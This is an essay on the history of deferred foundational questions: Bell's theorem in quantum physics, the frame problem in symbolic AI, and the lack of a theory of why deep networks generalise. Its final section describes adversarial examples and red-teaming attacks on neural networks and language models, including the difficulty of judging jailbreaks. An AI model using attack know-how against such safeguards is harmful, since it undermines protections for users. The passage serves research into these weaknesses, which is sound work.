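Albert Einstein thought that a quantum particle must have definite properties at all times, and that the wave function leaves some of them out. Physicists call the missing facts hidden variables. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule them out. In 1952 Bohm constructed a working theory with hidden variables, listed in the table as Bohmian mechanics. John Bell, a physicist from Belfast, recalled that he "saw the impossible done" while he was working at the British atomic research centre at Harwell.

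Bell wanted to know what was wrong with von Neumann's proof, but there was no English edition, so he asked a German-speaking colleague what it said. He concluded that von Neumann had assumed something that is true in quantum mechanics but that there is no reason to require of a rival theory. A proof is normally a good reason for a field to stop working on a question, but according to *Quantum foundations still not cemented*, a Physics Today review of a book by Adam Becker, people who didn't understand this proof used it as an excuse to ignore the alternatives.

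*Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) recounts that Bell offered his supervisor a talk on either particle accelerators or the foundations of quantum theory. The supervisor chose accelerators, and Bell set foundations aside for ten years. He returned to them during a leave of absence in the United States, where he wrote the 1964 paper containing his theorem.

A later, simplified version of the argument uses pairs of photons, the particles of light. The two photons in each pair fly apart, and each meets its own polarising filter, which it either passes through or doesn't. Each filter can be set to 0°, 60° or 120°. The photons are entangled, meaning that they share a single wave function, and whenever the two filters have the same setting, either both photons pass through or neither does.

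1. Suppose that neither photon can affect the other once they have separated. To agree every time the settings match, both must carry the same instructions for all three settings, for instance "pass at 0°, pass at 60°, stop at 120°".
2. There are three settings but only two possible responses, so at least two of the settings must have the same response.
3. If experimenters choose two different settings at random, the photons must therefore agree at least one time in three.
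4. Quantum mechanics predicts that they agree with probability cos²(60°), which is one time in four.

No set of instructions can produce a figure that low, so experiments could now test the disagreement. The theorem rules out hidden variables that act only locally. It does not rule out Bohm's theory, because in that theory distant particles influence each other, and it does not solve the measurement problem.

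### What happened to the people who worked on it

Few physicists noticed Bell's theorem at first. A widely used textbook by Albert Messiah had already assigned the controversy to the philosophy of science. Bell and a co-author wrote in the 1960s that the typical physicist thought such questions had long been answered, and that he would understand the answer "if ever he can spare twenty minutes to think about it". In 1969 John Clauser, Abner Shimony and two colleagues proposed the first practical experiment to test the theorem. The first two tests with visible light gave conflicting results. New experiments by Clauser and by Edward Fry in the mid-1970s supported quantum mechanics, and in 1982 Alain Aspect reported the same result in France with an apparatus that changed the filter settings while the photons were in flight.

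Clauser later described a "stigma" against any discussion of hidden variables. When Aspect visited Bell to discuss his plans, Bell first asked, "Have you a permanent position?" Aspect did, and Bell encouraged him but warned that most physicists thought the subject was for crackpots. Bell had built his own reputation in particle physics and accelerator design. This fits Zuckerman and Lederberg's conclusion from bacterial genetics that risky problems attract people who are already secure or who have little to lose.

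Others, such as Dieter Zeh in Germany, were less well protected. Zeh studied decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings makes the effects of a superposition practically impossible to detect. Physicists now accept decoherence as a standard part of the theory, but as late as the 1980s the work had serious consequences for Zeh and "disastrous ones for his students", Physics Today reports.

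Class size can't explain this hostility. France and West Germany had no large enrolment boom and kept philosophy in their textbooks, yet Aspect needed a permanent post and Zeh's students suffered. Freire traces much of the prejudice to the quarrel over Bohm's theory in the 1950s, when Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, dismissed it as "artificial metaphysics". It didn't help that Bohm's theory made no new predictions that anyone could test. Many physicists also believed that the founders had already settled the matter.

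Entanglement is now the basis of a well-funded field, quantum information science, which uses quantum effects for computing and secure communication. Kaiser, in *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, credits a group of underemployed physicists in 1970s Berkeley with helping to revive interest in the neglected questions. One of them, Nick Herbert, designed a device for sending signals faster than light. In showing why it couldn't work, other physicists proved in 1982 that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Quantum cryptography relies on this fact to stop an eavesdropper from copying the particles that carry a secret key. Bell died in 1990, and in 2022 Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments with entangled photons.

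### Whether physics gained or lost by waiting

There is a good argument for getting on with the calculations. In the decades after 1945, physicists invented the transistor and the laser, explained superconductivity and worked out most of the present theory of elementary particles without agreeing on what a wave function is. Their students became so skilled that, as Kaiser notes, some homework problems in the later editions of Schiff's textbook would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. Even Renato Renner, a theorist in Zurich who works on foundations, sees nothing wrong with just calculating, and told *Nature* that "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me".

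However, physicists already had the mathematics for Bell's theorem in 1935, when Einstein and two colleagues published the thought experiment behind it. In Zuckerman and Lederberg's sense, the theorem looks postmature by as much as 29 years. The experiments were probably less overdue, since they depended on good photon sources and detectors, and the tunable laser later made them far more accurate. Quantum information also had other origins. The first quantum scheme for sending a secret key, published in 1984, doesn't use entanglement. An earlier theorem might have brought the field forward by about ten years, but thirty seems unlikely, and any such figure is a guess.

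Physics could have had most of the benefits of deferral without this delay. Bell needed a leave of absence and the first experiments needed a handful of people, so the profession could have supported them at little expense. Most of the damage came from penalizing the few physicists who didn't want to wait. The subject did attract cranks, and some of the Berkeley group were also keen on psychic powers, but that is a weak defense of the penalties because Zeh and Aspect faced the same prejudice and their work was sound.

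Historians could compare countries to test how much was lost by deferring foundational questions. Aspect worked in France, Zeh in West Germany and Zeilinger in Austria, the three countries that Kaiser lists as having kept philosophy in their textbooks. But these three names were picked with hindsight, and Clauser and Shimony were American. A fair comparison would count both foundational and practical results per physicist, from about 1950 to 1980, in countries with and without the enrolment boom. If the countries that kept the philosophy produced more foundational work and no less practical work, deferring the questions hurt American physics. If they produced less practical work, and money and war damage didn't explain the gap, the American focus on calculation was the better choice.

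## Symbolic AI: the frame problem and the naming of programs

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, writing programs that stored facts as sentences or other symbols and followed explicit rules to draw conclusions from them. John McCarthy, who gave the field of AI its name, wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving that they would achieve its goal. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described an obstacle to this plan and named it the frame problem. Researchers have more or less solved the version that they could state in logic. But researchers in symbolic AI never solved the wider problem to which philosophers gave the same name, which is how a mind knows which facts matter to what it is doing.

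### What an action leaves unchanged

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a phone number and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises didn't guarantee that, after looking up the number, the caller would still have a telephone or the other person would still be at home.

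The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case with two rules:

- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. The rules only imply that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. To get the right answer, the programmer has to add that moving an object doesn't affect its colour, and that painting it doesn't affect its position. Such additions are called frame axioms.

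Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program that represents M actions and N properties needs nearly M × N frame axioms, one for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is close to 100,000 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in lecture slides that opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada also leave an object's colour unchanged.

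The obvious remedy is a single general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because it never lets a new premise cancel an old conclusion. The rule sometimes requires this, for instance when the programmer learns that someone moved the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. McCarthy and Hayes had sketched a similar approach for the phone call, which can fail because of a torn page, a blind caller or many other things. They warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

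### The Yale shooting problem

By the mid-1980s McCarthy had a more definite proposal. The programmer labels every exception to the general rule "abnormal", and a technique called circumscription then keeps only the outcomes in which as little as possible is abnormal. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, two computer scientists at Yale, noticed that hardly anyone had checked whether such logics gave the right answers on practical problems. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried a very small one, with four premises:

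1. At the start, a man is alive.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the man with a loaded gun kills him, and this is an exception to his staying alive.
4. Every fact remains true after every event, unless there is an exception.

Three events follow. Someone loads the gun, waits for a while, and shoots the man. The man should die, but the premises allow two outcomes:

| Event | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
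|---|---|---|
| Start | Man alive | Man alive |
| Load | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun loaded |
| Wait | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun no longer loaded (exception) |
| Shoot | Man dead (exception) | Man alive |

In the unintended outcome, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no stated reason, so the shot does no harm. Reasoning backwards can lead to this outcome. If the shot is normal and the man survives it, then by the third premise the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so something abnormal happened during the wait.

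Each outcome contains one exception, and every possible outcome must contain at least one. If the gun is still loaded when it is fired, the shooting is the exception, and if it isn't, the unloading is. Circumscription rejects an outcome only when another outcome avoids at least one of its exceptions without adding any. Here each outcome avoids the other's exception but adds its own, so neither is rejected, and the logic supports only the conclusions they share. It implies that the man is alive after the wait, but it doesn't determine whether he survives the shot.

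People reject the second outcome at once because waiting doesn't unload guns. But the general rule minimizes exceptions whether or not anything caused them.

Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in two other nonmonotonic logics. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring outcomes in which exceptions happen as late as possible, which favours the death over the unloading. Hanks and McDermott objected to a related repair on the grounds that such a preference was then the real theory of reasoning and the logic added nothing essential. The preference also fails in other cases. If someone parks a car overnight and finds it gone in the morning, the preference implies that the thief came at the last possible moment.

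McCarthy responded to the result in a message from January 1986, preserved in the Stanford AI laboratory's archive SAILDART (1986). He accepted that circumscription sometimes "doesn't do what we want" and wrote that it wasn't yet clear whether to change the technique, the premises or both. Many others also responded. Baker and Ginsberg added their own response in 1989, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, though they remarked that after such a "flurry of responses" it was hard to imagine what another could contribute.

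### Reiter's solution

The solution that most researchers came to accept is one that Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist in Toronto, published in 1991. It needs only classical logic. The programmer collects all the actions that can make a property true and all those that can make it false, and combines them into one "successor state axiom". Teaching slides from York University use the property of being on a table. If moving x to the table puts it there, and moving x onto some other object y takes it off, the axiom is:

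OnTable(x, do(a, s)) ≡ a = moveToTable(x) ∨ [OnTable(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y (a = move(x, y))]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. In words, x is on the table after an action exactly when either the action moved it there, or it was already there and the action didn't move it onto something else. The "exactly when" makes frame axioms unnecessary, because any action that the axiom doesn't mention leaves x where it was. The programmer needs one axiom for each property, instead of one for each action-property pair.

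The same method solves the shooting problem. The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action loaded it, or when it was already loaded and the action didn't unload it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and the man dies.

Reiter's method assumes that the programmer has listed every way in which a property can change. Reiter acknowledged its limited scope in the title of his paper, which calls it "a simple solution (sometimes)". It works best for actions with predictable results, and actions such as tossing a coin require additions to the method. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that the method shortens the description of the world but does not settle how a program can efficiently work out what is still true after a long series of actions. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the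 technical problem "more-or-less solved".

Reiter had proposed an earlier answer in 1980, a nonmonotonic rule called the frame default. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that nobody tried it on a specific problem for years, and that most people doubted it after the Yale example. But Hanks and McDermott had used that example to test a different rule, so researchers had lost confidence in an approach that nobody had refuted, as they had with neural networks in the 1970s. In 1987 researchers noticed that Prolog, a programming language already in use, worked much like Reiter's logic, and the frame default later became the basis of practical software.

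The leading figures in symbolic AI handled the technical problem well. They named it, published a damaging counterexample and worked on it until they had usable answers.

### How a mind knows what is relevant

The philosopher Daniel Dennett brought the frame problem into philosophy in 1978. He asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world". Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It has to change its beliefs about where the cup is and where any spoon in the cup is, but not its beliefs about the date or the room temperature. A simple robot could check every belief it has after every movement, but one that knew as much as a person would never finish.

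Most symbolic programs used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that an action directly changes and leaving the rest alone. This saves time, but the robot may miss the spoon. It would need a way to determine when it had checked enough, a difficulty that Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

To consider only what is relevant, the robot has to take account of what it is doing. If it is making tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it is the patch of shelf that the cup was covering. A programmer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot can recognise its context only by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, argued that this leads to "a regress of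 contexts".

Dennett made the point with a story about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first model pulls out the wagon that holds the battery without considering that the bomb is also on the wagon and will come out with it. Its designers build a second model that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while the robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third model, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is still outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore when the bomb explodes.

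Fodor thought the difficulty went deeper, because there is no limit in advance on what might turn out to be relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only because someone has already decided to look for those two things. Fodor wanted to know how a mind decides what to look for.

McDermott replied in 1987 that people overlook consequences too, as any beginner at chess knows, so a program shouldn't have to be perfect. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a robot never overlook one. It is a weaker answer to Fodor, who pointed out that people still stop considering consequences at some point, usually a sensible one, and that their mistakes don't explain how they do it.

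Symbolic programs had done best at games, puzzles and simplified "microworlds" of toy blocks, where the programmer decided beforehand which facts existed, so the question of which facts were relevant never arose. Researchers who wanted to build useful software could reasonably ignore that question. But it was a foundational problem for those who hoped to explain or reproduce human intelligence, because their methods would work in ordinary life only if someone could write down what is relevant to what.

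### How the question dropped out of daily work

Ten years before the Yale paper, McDermott had described one way researchers lose sight of such a question. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), he complained that they named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to explain. In a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

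McDermott applied the same test to programs that represented knowledge as a network of labelled links. Such a program might state that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Replacing the second label gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), and Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* reports that he thought this version "looks much more dubious". The program contained nothing else about happiness, and readers had been supplying the meaning themselves. Knowing what is relevant is a large part of understanding a story or a request, so naming a loop UNDERSTAND could make the problem of relevance look solved before anyone had worked on it.

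Philip Agre, who took a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, described the effect from his own experience in the field. Agre (1997) argues that AI researchers used words such as "planning" in two senses at once. A plan in a program was a specific data structure, a list of steps much like a program itself. Applied to people, "planning" meant any order or purpose in their behaviour. So if someone suggested that people mostly get through the day without plans in the first sense, colleagues took this as a claim that human behaviour has no order at all. The idea that knowledge is a model of the world was equally hard to dispute, because researchers could stretch "model" to fit any alternative.

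The favourite test problems also hid the difficulty. Agre notes that in proving theorems and solving puzzles, the symbols inside the program capture everything about the task that could affect the result, which isn't true of tasks in a kitchen. He spent a couple of years writing down small episodes from his life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes, and came to think that the theory of planning had little to do with how he got things done. By then he had trouble explaining this to anyone. Earlier, he had also found he couldn't read serious work in non-technical fields, because he tried to read all of it as a description of a machine.

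The constraint Agre describes came from his colleagues, who expected a result to be a working program. They told critics to build a better system first, much as later researchers would ask for a benchmark score. He doesn't describe the pressure that Joan Fujimura's cancer researchers faced to choose problems funders would support. His fellowship came from a foundation set up to support military research, and it paid him while he read phenomenology and literary theory. He doesn't accuse his colleagues of deceiving anyone, and he grants that the loose vocabulary was useful because it let researchers reuse a technique from a storytelling program in a later one that diagnosed diseases.

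The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in 1986 among builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in areas such as medicine. In her 1993 article *Engineering Knowledge*, she reported that the builders spoke of "extracting" knowledge, as if it were a substance stored in the expert's head. They typically interviewed a single expert and seldom watched experts at work. Forsythe argued that this method missed what experts know but cannot state, and what they know only as members of a group. An experienced doctor's sense of which details to pay attention to is largely that kind of knowledge, so the method tended to leave out what Dreyfus had said the programs lacked.

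This evidence consists of testimony and ethnography, without systematic measurement. McDermott's paper was a deliberately one-sided polemic, and he added that people in other fields would probably turn out to have equally bad faults. Agre wrote after leaving AI. *Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) discusses other computer scientists who described "waking up" from a narrow technical outlook, but people who never changed their minds don't write such accounts. Forsythe knew a few laboratories well, and others may have worked differently. A more systematic test would count how many programs in a random sample of planning papers from the 1970s and 1980s had to deal with facts that their designers hadn't selected in advance.

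Some AI researchers also knew of the wider problem. Philosophers argued about it loudly, and McDermott answered them in print. McCarthy and Hayes had begun by explicitly separating the representation of facts from the mechanism that uses those facts to decide what to do, and said that their paper dealt only with the representation. The tacit deferral came later and was partial. If Agre is right, by the 1980s a student could learn to build planners without finding out that the vocabulary left any problem open.

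In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT tried a different approach, building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without a detailed internal model. Dreyfus liked the direction, but thought the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded to a fixed set of features and not to changes in what mattered. Agre took a similar approach in his programs. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, concludes that Agre's lasting contribution was to make technical people examine their own assumptions, rather than to produce a workable alternative kind of AI.

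### Language models and relevance

Large language models are good at identifying what is relevant in everyday situations. When asked what else moves when a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, a current model will normally mention the spoon and leave out the room temperature. It learned this in training, without being given frame axioms or rules about contexts. Researchers disagree about what that means for the frame problem.

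One view is that the frame problem is solved. Fodor thought relevance was a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation, and a language model is a computation. If the question was whether a machine could ever pick out what matters from an open-ended range of topics, language models show that it can. This counts against Fodor more clearly than against Dreyfus, whose main target was explicit rules and representations. Dreyfus had put his hopes in a theory of the brain in which past experience shapes how a network of neurons responds, which is closer to a trained neural network than to anything McCarthy proposed. But he also thought that things matter to people because they have bodies and needs, and language models seem to pick out what matters without having either.

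Others think the problem has moved to deciding what goes into a model's context, the text it works on. A software agent working on a large program must choose which files to open before it knows what they contain, which is Fodor's question again. Models can also give weight to irrelevant information. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell in every model they tested, by up to 65%, and some models subtracted the five kiwis. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is better evidence that models can be uneven at judging relevance than that today's systems can't do it.

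The problem also arises when people give instructions to AI systems. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't think to add that it shouldn't knock over the vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses this example and notes its resemblance to the frame problem. A user can't list everything that an action *should* leave unchanged, much as McCarthy and Hayes couldn't list everything that it does leave unchanged. A model that knows what people usually care about can fill in much of the list, provided that it also acts on that knowledge.

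A third view, which fits the evidence best, is that researchers bypassed the problem. Dennett, Fodor and Dreyfus asked how a mind finds what is relevant, and the success of language models hasn't produced an answer that anyone can state. Engineers can describe the mechanism, called attention, that calculates how much weight to give each earlier part of the text as the model produces the next part. But training determines how it calculates those weights, and nobody has a general account of why they are usually sensible or when they won't be.

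McDermott's test is also useful for the name "attention". If engineers renamed it "G0034", the model would get the spoon right just as often, but "G0034 assigns the weights" would no longer sound like an explanation of how the model determines what is relevant. Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), an unsigned glossary entry, reports that McDermott's phrase for flattering names came back in 2025 and 2026 through the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's writing on models that produce "reasoning" before they answer.

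For many uses, the lack of an explanation does little harm, since people can check the answers. It matters more when somebody needs to know how a system will behave in an untried situation. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes considered a similar case, in which simulating natural selection on computer programs might produce an artificial intelligence that nobody understood. They thought this might work but seemed dangerous, because a program whose designer didn't understand its intelligence "might get out of control". They preferred to understand intelligence first, and expected that to succeed sooner.

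## Deep learning: success without a theory, and attacks that still work

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, reversed the order that McCarthy and Hayes preferred, because working systems came before the theory. Researchers built networks that recognise photographs and write essays, but they still can't fully explain why these networks work on examples outside their training data. They also discovered that an attacker can usually find an input that makes a network fail, and developers have never eliminated this weakness.

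### How benchmarks came to settle arguments

The rival schools of symbolic AI argued for decades without an agreed way to find out who was right. Their main American funder, the military research agency DARPA, eventually imposed one. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace it to speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had dismissively compared the subject's appeal to that of schemes for "extracting gold from the sea". In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a competition. Every team would transcribe the same unfamiliar recordings and share its methods, and the team with the most correct words would get the grant.

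In the first contest, in 1987, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used hand-written rules competed against the company BBN, which used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds and words tend to follow one another. BBN won narrowly. The next year, with more entrants, the statistical approach easily beat the rules. One speech researcher complained that the contests were "like being in first grade again". Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", but the counts of correct words were hard to dispute.

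Researchers call this arrangement the common task framework, or benchmarking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts: something to predict, a dataset split into training and test examples, a score, and a public leaderboard. A benchmark makes a problem do-able in Fujimura's sense almost at once, because anyone can download the data, and funders and reviewers both accept a single number as a result. A benchmark is also a proxy problem, since counting correct words, for example, did not measure whether a program had caught the meaning of a sentence.

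Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking later helped deep learning crowd out other kinds of machine learning. Several kinds competed through the 1990s and 2000s. In 2012, AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than its rivals'. Its design was nearly the same as that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million weights instead of 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. From then on, the safest way to get a publishable score was to take what a scientist at Apple called "the path of least resistance" and enlarge the best existing network.

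Their evidence consists of 45 interviews, archives, and keyword counts from 90,000 papers published at 14 venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the number on other methods stayed level. The other methods therefore made up a smaller share of a fast-growing field, but researchers kept working on them. Keyword counts can't show why researchers chose one method over another. Benchmarks had coexisted with a variety of methods for twenty-five years, which suggests that they didn't cause the concentration alone. Koch and Peterson also point to graphics chips, huge datasets, and money from companies such as Google and Facebook. A later paper on the same history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a two-way process in which benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and large networks are so opaque that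 it is difficult to judge them by anything else.

Benchmarks also help unpopular ideas gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to change people's minds. Dieter Zeh had nothing comparable to show physicists who disliked work on the foundations of quantum theory.

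Statisticians recommend locking test examples away, but machine learning researchers publish them online. Researchers who see their test results repeatedly may end up fitting their methods to the test. Still, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) is more critical, noting that the winner often depends on the choice of test set and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. Both can be right, because a benchmark that reliably detects a ten-point lead like AlexNet's may be useless for detecting a lead of half a point.

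### Why large networks generalise

A network generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Before deep learning, theorists had a good explanation of when this happens. A method that can only produce simple patterns is unlikely to fit the training data by luck, so if it fits, the pattern it found is probably real.

One measure of simplicity is called Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of n training examples, and label the example +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function h, among all those the method could produce, that best matches the tosses:

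R = average over many rounds of tosses of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the toss for example i, and h(xᵢ) is the function's answer for that example, also +1 or −1. R is close to 0 if no available function can match random tosses, and it is 1 if some function can always match them perfectly. With high probability, and apart from a small allowance for chance:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + R

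If a method makes no training errors and R is 0.05, it should get at most about 5% of new examples wrong. If R is 1, the formula guarantees only that the error rate won't exceed 100%.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran much the same test on real networks. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and gave every training photograph a random label, so that a frog might be labelled a truck. The networks memorised the random labels, and training took only modestly longer. The researchers had expected it to stall or slow down badly, because there was no longer anything to learn. The table shows results for a small version of a network called Inception and for a plainer network of about the same size. "Aids" are techniques meant to discourage memorising. Random guessing would score 10%.

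| Network | Training labels | Aids | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | True | Random cropping and weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Inception | True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network | True | None | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network | Random | None | 100% | 10.48% |

The account based on simplicity could not explain these results. A network that can memorise random labels has an R of about 1, so the formula guarantees nothing about its accuracy on new data. Yet the same network classified 86% of new photographs correctly after training on true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the algorithm as one that "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well".

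Switching off both aids, known as regularisation, lowered Inception's test accuracy by only about three points. With weight decay on, which penalises large weights, Inception could still memorise random labels, though AlexNet couldn't. These results weaken the explanation that regularisation keeps a large network simple in practice. Another explanation was stability, the idea that a training procedure generalises if replacing one example barely changes the result. Uniform stability, the version theorists could actually use, takes no account of the labels, so it can't explain why the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

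The plain network had slightly more weights than Inception and also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it did far worse on new photographs, so neither the number of weights nor the fit to the training labels can explain the difference.

The experiment doesn't rule out an explanation based partly on the data and the training process. Zhang and colleagues noted that in simple linear models, the usual training algorithm finds a solution with small weights even without a penalty on large ones. They didn't claim that this explained deep networks.

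### The alchemy dispute

Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the random-labels paper, shared a prize with Ali Rahimi at the main machine learning conference in December 2017. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had collected many tricks that worked but couldn't explain why they did.

Yann LeCun, who had set up Facebook's AI laboratory and designed the 1989 network that AlexNet resembled, replied at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than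 ten years. They had preferred methods with mathematical guarantees to ones that worked better, which LeCun compared to looking for lost keys under a street light.

LeCun's examples are real, but he leaves out cases like the transistor, which physicists needed quantum mechanics to develop. His account of the lost decade is also incomplete. Koch and Peterson report that neural networks fell out of favour in the early 2000s largely because they were slow and awkward to train. Still, faster chips and a benchmark result brought them back without any new theory, which supports his main point.

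In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that the problem was more with teaching than with theory, because newcomers to the field saw only magic. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and regretted that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". They conceded that one of their examples of unstable training was an ordinary software bug. They also said they admired the trick of batch normalisation because it works so well, although Rahimi had criticised it as poorly understood.

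By this point the two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. Both wanted to understand deep learning, but Rahimi and Recht wanted more people to work on that now. LeCun, a leader of the field, explicitly and publicly deferred that work, content for inventors to go first. Others deferred it as a joke. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He ended a 2020 paper on some improvements to it with "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

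### What theorists can explain by 2026

Developers didn't wait. AlexNet's 60 million weights seemed a lot in 2012, and by 2023 Meta's language model Llama 2 had 70 billion.

Theorists are now fairly optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training is emerging that will resemble mechanics in physics. Yet they call present understanding "primitive" and the training of large models "more alchemy than science", even though they have every reason to emphasize their progress.

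Some of the theory is already useful. Before training a network, developers have to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights. They find a good one by trial and error, which takes too much compute for the largest models. Under the usual settings, the best rate falls as networks get wider, so developers can't copy it from a small model. Theorists studied imaginary networks of infinite width and worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays almost constant. Developers can now tune a small model and use the result on a large one. Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully account for how well this works at realistic widths.

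Researchers have made less progress on the puzzle of the random labels. Many theorists think that training favours simple functions even though the network could represent complicated ones. Simon and colleagues agree that this idea captures something important, but say researchers still have to specify how the network's design, the training algorithm and the data produce such a preference. Researchers also lack a dependable way to tell from a trained network how well it will generalise, as *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues.

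### Adversarial examples

From 2013 onwards, researchers reported that they could make accurate image classifiers fail by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Such an input is called an adversarial example. If f(x) is the network's correct answer for the image x, an attacker looks for a small change δ such that:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i

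Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so this common version of the rule lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that such changes can often reduce a classifier from better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

For a decade, researchers published attacks on neural networks and defences against them. Attacking models to find their failures, now called red-teaming, has also become a common subject of alignment papers. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, judge that even the problem of small changes to images that fool networks is still largely unsolved. Researchers don't fully understand why networks have this weakness, and many have tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak.

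The limit of 8/255 was always a proxy, because a real attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Researchers knew this, but argued that a secure network must at least withstand tiny changes. The limit also made the problem precise, so they could count the misclassified images, use the network's own weights to search automatically for strong attacks, and for some defences prove that no change within a given size would succeed.

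When language models arrived, much of the field turned to them with the older problem still unsolved. Rando and colleagues argue that this shift made every part of the work harder. An attack on an image classifier only has to produce a wrong answer, but an attack on a chatbot has to produce a "harmful" one, a term with no formal definition. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, and many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers also have no natural limits. They can type anything, and in some studies they can retrain the model. An automatic search can change a pixel slightly but not a word, and when the paper appeared, people were still better than programs at finding the worst inputs.

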